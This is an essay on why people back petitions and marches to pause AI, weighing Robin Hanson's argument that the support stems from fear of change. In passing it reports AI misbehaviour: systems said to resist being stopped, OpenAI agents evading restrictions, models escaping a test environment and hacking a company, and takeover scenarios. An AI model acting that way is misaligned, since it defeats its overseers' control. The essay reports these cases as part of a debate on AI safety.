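# Why people support pausing AI, and whether they are driven by fear of change

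## The petitions, and what a signature shows

A pause on AI is a halt, for a set time or until certain conditions hold, to training AI systems above some level of capability. Training is the stage at which a company builds a new model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, so a pause would delay new systems but leave today's in use. An open letter brought the idea to a wide public in March 2023. Campaigners have since published more petitions, some milder than that letter and some much stricter. They argue that companies are building AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Critics, most directly the economist Robin Hanson, reply that much of the support comes from fear of change, meaning an aversion to a future because it differs from the present, not because of a specific harm expected in it. Testing that claim requires knowing what the supporters signed.

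### What each petition asks for

The March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014. FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. FLI said it was not calling for "a pause on AI development in general". A week later, its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect products already on the market and would apply only to the few companies able to train such large models. The labs did not pause, and in 2025 the news site The Decoder concluded in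 *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that the letter had made no difference to the industry's pace.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signers did not ask anyone to stop developing AI, though people often group the statement with the pause letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it, but according to Fortune (2023) he had criticised the earlier letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Believing that AI might kill everyone is therefore separate from wanting a pause, and at least one prominent signer held that belief without accepting the pause the letter proposed.

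In October 2025, FLI published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay in force until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This goes much further than the 2023 letter in that the prohibition has no end date and might never lift. It is also narrower, because a lab could train models far beyond GPT-4 and still comply as long as it stopped short of superintelligence, and a signer could be content with that.

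One of the 33 principles in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, is a prohibition on superintelligence, on the same two conditions as before. Most of the declaration covers other matters, ranging from child protection and data privacy to criminal penalties for executives. Hardin (2026), announcing it for FLI, wrote that a coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media voices and progressive organisations drafted it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The online campaign group Ekō has taken the declaration to the general public with a much shorter text, *The Human Statement*. Its signers commit only to the sentence "I support meaningful human control of powerful AI", which includes neither a pause nor a prohibition.

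Online video creators lead Team Human, another 2026 campaign. People who sign its statement, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, "call for a global slowdown through international agreements", and CAIS promises to deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signers are calling for a slowdown rather than a halt, and the statement doesn't specify how much AI development should slow or for how long.

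The strictest demands come from supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Individual users of Resistbot, a service that sends people's letters to Congress, wrote two of the petitions for the bill. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* backs the bill, and its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* also calls for a worldwide ban. Organisations run other petitions, including Food & Water Watch's *Congress* and Civic Shout's *Stop Big Tech from Building Uncontrollable AI*, for which no signature totals are available.

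Employees of the AI companies have their own petition, "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026. They want the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't ask for a stop or a pause. They leave open whether anyone should use the tools to slow the research. The programmer and blogger Willison recorded the number of signers a few days after the petition appeared.

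| Petition | Demand | Until when | Latest count | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | 31,810 (3 August 2026) | Future of Life Institute |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in | 71,390 (26 July 2026) | Future of Life Institute |
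| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March 2026) | 33 principles, one of them the prohibition above | Same two conditions | 908 people and 313 organisations (undated) | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| The Human Statement (2026) | Meaningful human control of powerful AI | No halt requested | 340,000 (early September 2026) | Ekō |
| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | Tools for slowing AI research | No halt requested | 1,324 (2 August 2026) | Willison |
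| Team Human (2026) | Global slowdown by international agreement | No end stated | No total available | |
| Resistbot petitions for the Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Pause: until a new regulator sets safety rules | 1,309 (22 September 2026) and 645 (18 September 2026) | Resistbot and Resistbot |

Some of these counts are uncertain. The counter on the 2023 letter has also shown 33,705, so the safest figure is "more than 30,000", which *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) gave on the letter's first anniversary. The superintelligence statement had over 15,000 names on the day of its launch, by the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) count, and over 50,000 within weeks, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in late July 2026, but FLI's general list of letters showed 134,015 in early August.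 It is unclear whether the extra names were new or whether FLI had counted differently. Adding the rows together would not give the total number of people who signed, because one person can sign every petition and the 71,390 already includes 5,000 names from an identical petition by Ekō.

"Supporting a pause" can therefore mean wanting a six-month halt, a prohibition that may never end, or a way for governments to slow AI development if they ever need to. Many of the 340,000 people who signed Ekō's statement may have had no view about a pause.

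### What a signature can and cannot show

A genuine signature shows that someone was willing to put their name to a text, but organizers have to check that signatures are genuine. In 2023, FLI's letter leaked early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed it. FLI now checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names.

For most people, signing also takes only a name, an email address and perhaps half a minute, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly they feel. Signing is riskier for some. When the software developer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of AI company employees on the day it came out, 267 of the 1,134 signers had withheld their names. Nearly a quarter seem to have seen some risk in being identified, which makes the 867 named signatures more informative than a click on a campaign page.

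Signers also select themselves, and nobody counts the people who read a petition without signing it or never saw it. A total therefore measures a campaign's reach at least as much as the public's opinion, and campaigners can buy reach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the own channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. Resistbot charges about $10 to promote one of its petitions to 160 people by text message. The two Resistbot petitions had fewer than 2,000 signatures between them in September 2026, yet Team Human cites a poll from the same month in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The table therefore doesn't show that the public likes weak demands and dislikes strict ones.

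Then there is the wording, and by this I mean

 the preamble above the signature box as much as the text itself. Ekō has offered the Pro-Human campaign to the public under several headings. On Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* page, the reader first meets "Billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", racing to conquer AI at all costs. Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* opens instead with safety engineering, and with the alarming assertion that some of the most powerful systems are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". A Change.org version, *Sign If You Agree*, begins with who profits from personal data. Civic Shout, campaigning for the Sanders–Casar bill, leads with an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents evaded the company's restrictions. A person might sign the first out of resentment of the rich and the last out of worry about losing control of AI. These preambles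 are better evidence of what organisers expect to move people than of what did move them.

People also sign texts they only partly agree with. FLI wrote of the 2023 letter that "not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the American labour federation, attached a statement to the Pro-Human declaration supporting "the spirit" of the principles and setting out its own priorities, such as collective bargaining and copyright. Even people who fully agree with a text can interpret it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who backed the superintelligence statement, told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the same statement, wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that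 building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that nobody should build it until that risk is very low.

Lists of signatures mostly don't include reasons. Of the 1,134 employees on akrolsmir's list, 70 (about 6%) left a public comment. Signers who do explain themselves can give very different reasons. Three creators who signed the Team Human statement cited an incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a company, the protection of the natural environment, and misinformation. Only the first has much to do with the statement's argument that AI is outrunning human control.

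Unlike a petition, a poll includes people who are opposed or indifferent, because the pollster chooses whom to ask, and it shows what share of respondents hold each view. In FLI's poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 80% chose a future with humans in charge and strong oversight, 10% chose fast and lightly regulated AI, and 10% were unsure. But answering a poll takes even less effort than signing a petition, and respondents may never have thought about the matter before being asked. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In this poll, the first option combined human control with child protection, privacy and corporate accountability, so a voter who cared only about children's safety had good reason to pick it.

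Attending a march takes much more effort than signing a petition. Marchers give up at least an afternoon, often have to travel, and must be willing to be seen. They are therefore likely to care a good deal, though some will have come because a friend asked them. The size of a march is very weak evidence of how many people who stayed at home agree.

### Motive and justification

None of these acts is enough to show why a person supports a pause. "Why" can refer to a motive, which is what causes someone to hold or act on a view, or to a justification, which is a reason in favour of the view, whether or not it caused anyone to hold it.

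Suppose a woman urges her brother not to buy a house three hundred miles away, telling him that the cellar floods, when her real reason is that she would miss him. The cellar may still flood. If her brother works out her motive, he has reason to rely less on her word and check the cellar himself, but not to conclude that it is dry. Equally, finding a foot of water there would not prove that flooding was what worried her.

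Petitions give reasons, but very few of the signers wrote them. FLI's staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several other organisations. Everyone else first learned of it when asked to sign. Hanson's charge is about motives, which a signature does not show. Someone who dreads any unfamiliar future leaves the same kind of entry on the list as someone who has spent years studying how AI systems fail. Telling them apart requires asking them, as interviewers did with some of the 2023 signers, though people may not always know their own motives.

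## The argument that support for a pause is fear of change

Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 before he turned to economics, published two essays in April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter. The first, on his own blog, is about how people react to visions of the future. In the second, for the online magazine Quillette, he applies the same diagnosis to the people who signed the letter. He had no study of their motives, so his evidence is mostly what he has seen in four decades around futurists and their audiences, and an argument about how strange the future would be even if nobody built AI.

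### Hanson's case

In Hanson's experience, most people are vaguely optimistic about the distant future until someone describes it in plausible detail, and then they recoil. He saw this happen with *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulated human brains running on computers. He thinks people who believed such a world could happen might well want laws to prevent it, but most comfort themselves that it is science fiction and can't really happen. On his account, chatbots took away that comfort by letting people who had never thought about a world full of capable AIs talk to something that most of them struggled to tell from a human. They could then picture such a world, it frightened them, and they began to support regulation, including a pause.

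Many supporters of a pause say they fear that future AIs will be "unaligned", meaning that the AIs won't reliably want what humans want. Hanson replies that our human descendants wouldn't reliably want what we want either. Human culture has changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. People alive today may then have to share the world with more powerful descendants whose values are foreign to them. He thinks this is uncomfortably close to "foom", the scenario in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone. He grants that foom would be faster and that a lone AI would be less likely than a whole society to let older minds keep their property. Otherwise, the main difference is that the newcomers would be machines rather than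 human descendants, and he doubts that this matters much.

Hanson also argues that if people had understood what was coming, they would probably have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world, as he thinks they did with nuclear energy. If change has been good on the whole, he says, people have benefited partly from not foreseeing it. He therefore thinks it is dangerous for the public to foresee change, because voters may stop AI, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

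Hanson's Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, applies this argument to the moratorium petition, which had about ten thousand names at the time. Hanson asks why people are so willing to "other" AIs, or single them out as a group for suspicion and exclusion. He attributes this partly to prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly to "simply fear of change, inflamed by our ignorance". He thinks people imagine more dangers when they know less, and that this is why "doomers", as he calls the people most worried about AI, have so many different fears. He spends most of the essay answering those fears one at a time, mainly with economics. For example, he argues that competing firms will test their AIs because they are liable for the damage, and that people can insure themselves against a sudden loss of jobs.

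In August 2023 he added an evolutionary version of the argument in another Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*. His guess was that recent advances had made human-level AI seem real, and that this had triggered an instinctive fear of strange and powerful rivals.

Hanson doesn't set his case out in steps, but as an argument about a pause it needs these:

1. Fear of change causes most of the support for a pause.
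2. Fear of change does not track danger. People would feel it about a harmless future as readily as about a deadly one.
3. So the support is weak evidence that a pause is right.

### Does fear of change cause most of the support?

Some researchers had been warning about AI for years, but a petition for a pause drew a large number of signatures only after the public had tried a chatbot. Fear of a newly vivid future would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary learning. A hiker who ignores a sign about bears but turns back on finding fresh tracks is reacting to something that is both vivid and good evidence of a bear. ChatGPT frightened people and informed them at the same time, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of the two led them to support a pause.

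Hanson's own polling counts somewhat against his argument. He asked his roughly 77,000 Twitter followers for their main fear about AI, and most of those who answered chose foom, a scenario that ends with everyone dead. That is a specific harm, not just an unfamiliar future, though the followers of a futurist economist are hardly typical of the public. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) is just as specific, putting the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

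People's stated fears may not be their real motives, though, and Hanson could reply that foom is only an exaggerated version of a future they would dread anyway. One test would be to describe to the same people an equally strange future in which nobody dies. If they objected just as strongly, the deaths would not be the source of their objection.

Many people who worry about AI also like technology. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that his "strong default" is to welcome advances in science and technology and to suspect that people worry about them too much. He made a "big exception" for AI, and added that "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". His stated reason for the exception is AI's potential for "unprecedentedly rapid and radical transformation", which on its face is a worry about the size of the change.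 But he also names a specific harm, estimating a chance of between 10% and 90% that misaligned AI ends up running the world if developers build it soon and on the present course.

People who build AI for a living are even less likely to fear change itself. In *Pacing consensus*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who hopes that "voluntary slowdowns" will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. A slowdown is milder than a pause, but Pachocki wants to slow a change he has spent his career bringing about.

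Hanson answers this in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026), a post directed at supporters of a pause. He grants that most doomers, past and present, welcomed some earlier big changes and could describe scenarios in which the new one led to huge losses. He thinks this is normal for people who resist a change, because almost every big change is unprecedented in some respect and so there is always a reason to treat it as an exception. He says that places that blocked such changes have on average done badly, so he wants concrete reasons to expect AI to turn out worse than the changes before it.

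In *AI Risks Are Not Fundamentally Unique* (2026), Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, argues against making an exception for AI while supporting other technology. He says that if AI can replace human labour, it will soon drive most innovation and most of the rise in living standards, so supporting all technology except AI would be like supporting all technology except electricity in 1880.

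Both answers are about whether a pause would be wise, and neither shows that fear of change motivates its supporters. A person can sincerely like technology, sincerely make one exception, and be badly wrong about what would be lost by making it. Hanson's concession also limits his argument. If the people who resist AI welcomed earlier changes, a general aversion to change can't fully explain why they resist this one. He needs a narrower explanation, such as a recoil from whichever change has just become easy to picture.

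Karnofsky and Pachocki are unusual in having thought about AI for years, so their reasons are poor evidence of what motivates the tens of thousands of people who signed a petition, let alone the millions whom a poll represents. Fear of change could explain why those people support a pause even if it doesn't explain why the advocates do.

### Does the fear track danger?

Even if fear of change causes most of the support for a pause, this would matter little if people mostly feared the changes that really were dangerous. Hanson thinks they don't, because the people who are alarmed by unaligned AIs stay calm about unaligned humans. When he put this to his readers, most answered that future humans would at least share far more of our values, but he thought they couldn't say much about why.

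In a long reply to the charge of othering, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls parts of it "uncompelling and implausible", though he thinks Hanson is "pointing at a real discomfort". He says the people most worried about AI are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that they would run on silicon. They worry about how AIs would behave. Carlsmith acknowledges that people have a long and ugly history of mistaking "different" for "dangerous", but he argues that some differences are dangerous. If you would never murder anyone and Bob would, you have good reason to be nervous when Bob gains power.

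Hanson argues that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people, or to fill the future with things that nobody today would value. He expects designers to make AIs think and act roughly as humans do, so that they can fit into human jobs, and he expects the law to restrain AIs as it restrains us. In the April Quillette essay, he points out that economists explain the rarity of theft and revolt mainly by the threat of punishment and disapproval, and only secondarily by conscience. Carlsmith thinks both arguments are too hasty. In his view, an AI could do a human's job without having a human's values, and the threat of punishment works because the rest of society is stronger than the offender, which might stop being true if AIs held most of the hard power.

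Hanson can say that AIs wouldn't act as a bloc. He rejects the idea that they will merge into a single agent, and he argues that anyone who joins in a violent seizure of property has to worry about being the next target. That gives AIs a reason to respect one another's property, but it is less clear why it would protect humans if they were by then too weak to be worth including in any coalition.

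Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's other claim, that human values will drift a long way even without AI. If they drift so far that our descendants want things we would find worthless even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares how the future goes has a reason to try to steer human values as well, and no reason to relax about AI.

Hanson argues that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values to match theirs. Carlsmith answers that almost any beings, even ones who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad of the process that produced them, so our gladness proves little. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. If good arguments could have shown Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preserving it for ever would have been a mistake by his own standards. But this is reassuring only if reason drove the change in values, and Hanson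 denies that it mostly did. Carlsmith still shares Hanson's unease about any generation trying to control the values of all later ones.

Hanson's favourite answer is that AIs are our descendants. He says evolution has made creatures wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their offspring, even very different offspring. We are making AIs largely out of our own writing, and they inherit our culture. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he insists that he means the word literally. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing has caused to resemble it, and that human evolution has long run mainly through culture rather than DNA. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author. A pebble that another pebble knocks in the same direction also counts as a descendant, though not a very valuable one.

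Readers of that post were unpersuaded, with some reason. One wrote that people are attached to particular children, and to humanity because of traits that humans share, such as the capacity for human-like experience. People rarely value descendants merely for being descendants, so calling AIs descendants doesn't make people care about them. Nor should people want something just because natural selection favours it. They can also accept that their descendants will be very strange and still object to being killed by them.

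Hanson's question about why human descendants should worry us less also has a more direct answer. They will have human brains, bodies and emotions, which keep their values within some range, however wide. An engineered mind need not have any comparable limit. Hanson responds that the human range is already terrifying enough. In a debate that the game designer Frank Lantz wrote up in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the argument for similarity is that school and cultural pressure make humans what they are, and could do the same for AIs. But a child starts school with most of what makes a person already in place. Whether training on human text can give an AI those things is a question about AI, and we can't answer it by examining the psychology of the people who worry about it.

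Hanson's own account also suggests that the fear is more closely tied to real danger than it would be if the argument were right. In the August Quillette essay, he describes it as a fear of strange and powerful others that "grows with their strangeness and powers". Strangeness may be a poor guide to danger, but power is a fairly good one, since a weak enemy can do little harm. People with this instinct would often be afraid without good reason, but they would still be afraid more often when there was real danger.

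Hanson sometimes shows sympathy for this fear. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he compares worries about AI with worries about immigrants and rebellious youth, but grants that many people have "deep and reasonable fears" of big long-term changes. In the April essay, he accepts that humanity may have been lucky with change so far, and that a system allowing only widely approved changes might be worth considering. His complaint there is that AI "isn't the fundamental problem", which does not imply that the fear has nothing to do with danger.

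The historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, defends the alarmed experts by pointing to their record. He writes that for a decade their predictions about AI sounded insane but turned out right, while the people who dismissed AI as hype kept getting it wrong. This record counts against Hanson's suggestion that ignorance fed the alarm, at least among experts. But the predictions were mainly about what AI would be able to do, and the experts could be right that AI will be powerful yet wrong that it will turn on its makers.

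### What a bad motive does to the evidence

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because its cause is not reliably connected to the truth. For example, a woman might believe it is 4:12 because the clock on the wall shows that time. If a colleague tells her that the clock stopped last week, she no longer has a reason to believe it is 4:12, though it still might be. She would commit the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from, if she concluded that it can't be 4:12 because she got the time from a stopped clock.

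If Hanson is right that people support a pause because they fear change, the fact that so many people agree would not be a reason to think a pause is right. Any other reasons for a pause would be unaffected.

How much fear of change weakens support for a pause as evidence that AI is dangerous depends on how many supporters are fearful, and on whether anyone knows the number. Suppose that 500 people in a group of a thousand dread any large change and would back a pause whatever the facts. Of the other 500, 300 would back it if AI were dangerous, but only 100 if it were not. Total support is then 800 if AI is dangerous and 600 if it is safe. A person chosen at random from the whole group is only one and a third times as likely to support a pause if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, while a person chosen from those without the dread is three times as likely. Support from the whole group is therefore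 still evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than support from those without the dread.

Nobody knows how many people belong in the fearful group. If it had 750 people instead of 500, and the remaining 250 behaved as before, support in the *safe* world would be 750 plus 50, or 800 again. A pollster who found 800 supporters couldn't tell which world this was. So it matters whether fear of change causes most of the support or only some of it, and a large total can't settle the question.

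This damages only arguments that rely on numbers. The claim that AI companies can't yet control what they are building is about AI, so anyone who disagrees has to answer it on its merits, as Hanson tries to do. His strongest objections to a pause aren't about motives either. In *This Time Is Always Different* he argues that people learn about AI mostly by using it, so a pause would teach them little, that the powers needed to enforce a global pause are frighteningly large, and that bodies with the power to hold back a change until it seems safe have typically blocked it indefinitely. The last claim is too sweeping. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* concludes that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, but it lists moratoriums that ended quickly, including the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and one on gain-of-function research in 2014. It also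 lists some that became lasting bans, such as those on human cloning.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson worried that if too many people raised the alarm about AI before the problem was acute, the public would come to see such concerns as "erroneous fear mongering" and take them less seriously when it mattered. Habitually attributing warnings to the psychology of the people who give them would have the same effect.

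Opponents of a pause have motives too. The companies that build AI stand to lose a great deal of money from one. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* describes developers as choosing between carrying on, which might kill everyone, and stopping, which would certainly wreck their profits. It says this creates "too much pressure to distort their beliefs". Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, discusses the industry's lobbying and draws comparisons with tobacco in *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* (2026), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode.

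Hope for what superintelligence could bring, as well as money, could bias opponents of a pause. The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. Someone could hold that hope without owning shares in an AI company, and a strong hope can distort a person's sense of the odds about as much as a strong fear can. Hanson opens his August 2023 essay by saying that he is disappointed with how little of the promised future has arrived, and he blames hesitation and fear. A critic could say that this disappointment makes him a less neutral judge of whether to slow down.

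These replies don't make the number of supporters good evidence for a pause. If motives make opinions on both sides unreliable, we can learn little from how many people support or oppose a pause, and people have to go back to the arguments about AI.

A head count can matter for another reason, though. If a town votes against a new bypass because most residents like the place as it is, the council might think them sentimental, but it could hardly throw out their votes, which express what they want for their town and aren't estimates of traffic. Some support for a pause is similarly a request for a say in a change that will affect people, and those who make it don't need to show that their dislike of the change reflects its danger. The superintelligence statement, for instance, makes public buy-in a condition in its own right. Marchers in London, whose photograph heads Gardels's *Conceding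 AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026), called for a pause until there was legislation with safety measures and "democratic controls".

This claim has limits, because a bypass mostly affects the people who vote on it, whereas a pause would also affect people in other countries, patients waiting for treatments that AI might speed up, and generations not yet born. Hanson's remark that earlier generations would have voted down the modern world is strongest here, because they would have had a right to be heard, yet their decision would have left us worse off. People with a right to be heard can also be mistaken, so a government could give weight to the public's wishes while still believing that a pause was a mistake.

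### What the explanation predicts

People may not know their own motives, so their behavior is a better test of Hanson's explanation than what they say. If fear of change causes most of the support for a pause, four things should follow.

*Supporters should be wary of new technology in general.* Someone who dislikes change itself should also be wary of gene editing and driverless cars. If supporters are instead motivated by a belief about AI, their attitudes to AI should differ from their attitudes to other new technologies. A fair test would ask about technologies that are still new to the respondents, rather than railways or vaccines, since, as Hanson points out, people who resist a change have usually accepted earlier ones.

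*If Hanson is right, support should hardly change with the stated size of the danger or the benefit.* A researcher could tell some people that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten and others that it is one in ten thousand, or could vary how many diseases AI is likely to cure. People who weigh harms and benefits should respond to the difference. Similar answers across the groups would favour Hanson's view, though some people won't believe the figures, and others may think one in ten thousand is too high when everyone's life is at stake. The most informative version would ask participants to imagine that the danger was almost zero.

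If fear of change drives support for a pause, people should favor an option more merely because it is the existing state. Psychologists have found this bias in experiments on other choices, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a check for it, the reversal test. For AI, it isn't obvious which option is the existing state. A pause would preserve the world as people know it but interrupt an industry that has been advancing for years, so a person who hates disruption could object to either pausing or continuing. To test for the bias, an experimenter would therefore have to describe the same policy to some people as already in force and to others as a proposal, and see whether the first group liked it more.

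*The reasons should vary while the conclusion stays fixed.* Hanson's idea that fears expand to fill a gap in knowledge implies that if you relieve someone of one worry, another will take its place. A researcher would have to follow individuals to test this, because a group in which one person fears for jobs, another for children and a third for the species may just be a coalition, like the three creators who signed the Team Human statement for different reasons. One person can also have several sensible reasons. Someone who rejects a used car because it is overpriced, rusty and uses too much fuel can reasonably still reject it after the dealer lowers the price. The strongest evidence for Hanson's explanation would be people who gave up every reason they had offered and still wanted the pause as much as before.

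## What signers and marchers say

For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signers of FLI's pause letter in the spring of 2023 and asked why they had signed. These included the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. Thirty-seven replied, about a quarter, and 21 of those gave interviews. Most were experts, because FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry before publishing the letter. The students heard from computer scientists, law professors and chief executives on five continents.

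### The early signers

Hardly any of them signed hoping for a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one, and he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. A large majority did not believe in the letter's apocalyptic scenario. But some liked the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit", and Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer, wanted people to have more time to prepare.

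A few signers mostly disagreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", but he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he expected the famous names on the letter to attract attention. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

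Most of them hoped to influence developers, governments or the public. Some wanted to help developers, whom they saw as trapped in a race that no company could leave without losing to the others. Reiner said the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", though Perilli thought nobody with a chance to build human-level AI first would let a group of researchers get in the way. Others wanted to influence governments. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Nearly everyone hoped to improve the public's understanding of AI. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy with that and some proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

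This is a problem for Hanson's explanation, whether or not the signers were afraid. He is explaining why people want to stop AI, but many of these signers either didn't want to stop it or didn't think the letter would. All of them did believe that companies were developing AI too fast.

Nearly all their worries arose because nobody, including the developers, understood how the models worked. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding it), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just put one up and let the public try it. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, said programmers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI there might be only "one shot at getting something right".

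Their other worries were more varied. Barto expected propagandists to use AI to manipulate politics, Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, and John Edwards, a retired management professor, feared that people would believe only what they heard face to face. Most of the interviewees mentioned jobs. Perilli, who had represented one of the world's largest automation projects until a few months earlier, said he had never before felt that technology was a serious risk to employment. Reiner thought a handful of companies were close to being more powerful than the largest nations. Very few interviewees brought up the environment.

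Most of these concerns are about specific harms, some of which had already begun. A few remarks are closer to unease about change itself. Reiner expected the largest transformation of work in history, and Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student, felt "vaguely threatened" by machines that could do creative work. But even Tenka had a specific loss in mind, since he writes and does mathematics himself.

Every respondent was also excited about some part of AI, unsurprisingly, since most of them work in it. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, looked forward to new drugs, and the philosopher Steve Petersen to fusion energy and cures for cancer. One anonymous signer would not have given up the benefits of the industrial revolution or the internet, but wished people had understood the harms of each much sooner. Hanson may be right that such foresight would have prevented the benefits too,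 but someone who is glad of both changes and wants more forethought about the next one is not showing an aversion to change.

James Koppel, who trains software engineers, disagreed with most of the others about extinction. He thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 weren't safe to develop at all, and that nobody should pursue AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. This is at least a rule about danger, because it would allow an AI that had no chance of killing everyone. But it leaves out how much good the AI might do, and few people who take extinction seriously would put the chance below 1%.

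There are good reasons to be cautious about the paper. It was coursework and wasn't peer reviewed, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to a tiny sample and "unabashed sampling bias". They heard from signers who chose to explain themselves, and someone who had signed out of vague dread might have been less willing to spend half an hour talking about it. The paper uses "many", "several" or "few" instead of numbers, so we can't rank the worries with much confidence. The interviewees also read and approved what the students wrote about them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to tidy up their reasons.

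The students were sympathetic, too. They blame the AI race on Moloch, their name for destructive competition, taken from a monster in an Allen Ginsberg poem, though they note that only Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the name. They end with their own plea for computer scientists to slow down. MIT News quotes Wired's summary of the paper, that "relatively few" signers were worried about a looming threat to humanity. That summary is fair to the 37 signers, but they were talking about GPT-4 in 2023 and can't speak for the tens of thousands who signed without an invitation.

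### The marches of 2026

PauseAI, which took its name from the letter, began in the Netherlands in May 2023 and has since grown into a network of national groups, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). On 28 February 2026, its British branch marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new campaign that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people and said they were demanding that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. In *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), published by the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion UK, a volunteer remembered "thousands". That is almost certainly too high, because Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak.

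The marchers had come for very different reasons. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and got a loud "no" each time. A picture-book artist had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything", because she believed companies were scraping artists' work to replace them. Many marchers talked about the water that data centres use.

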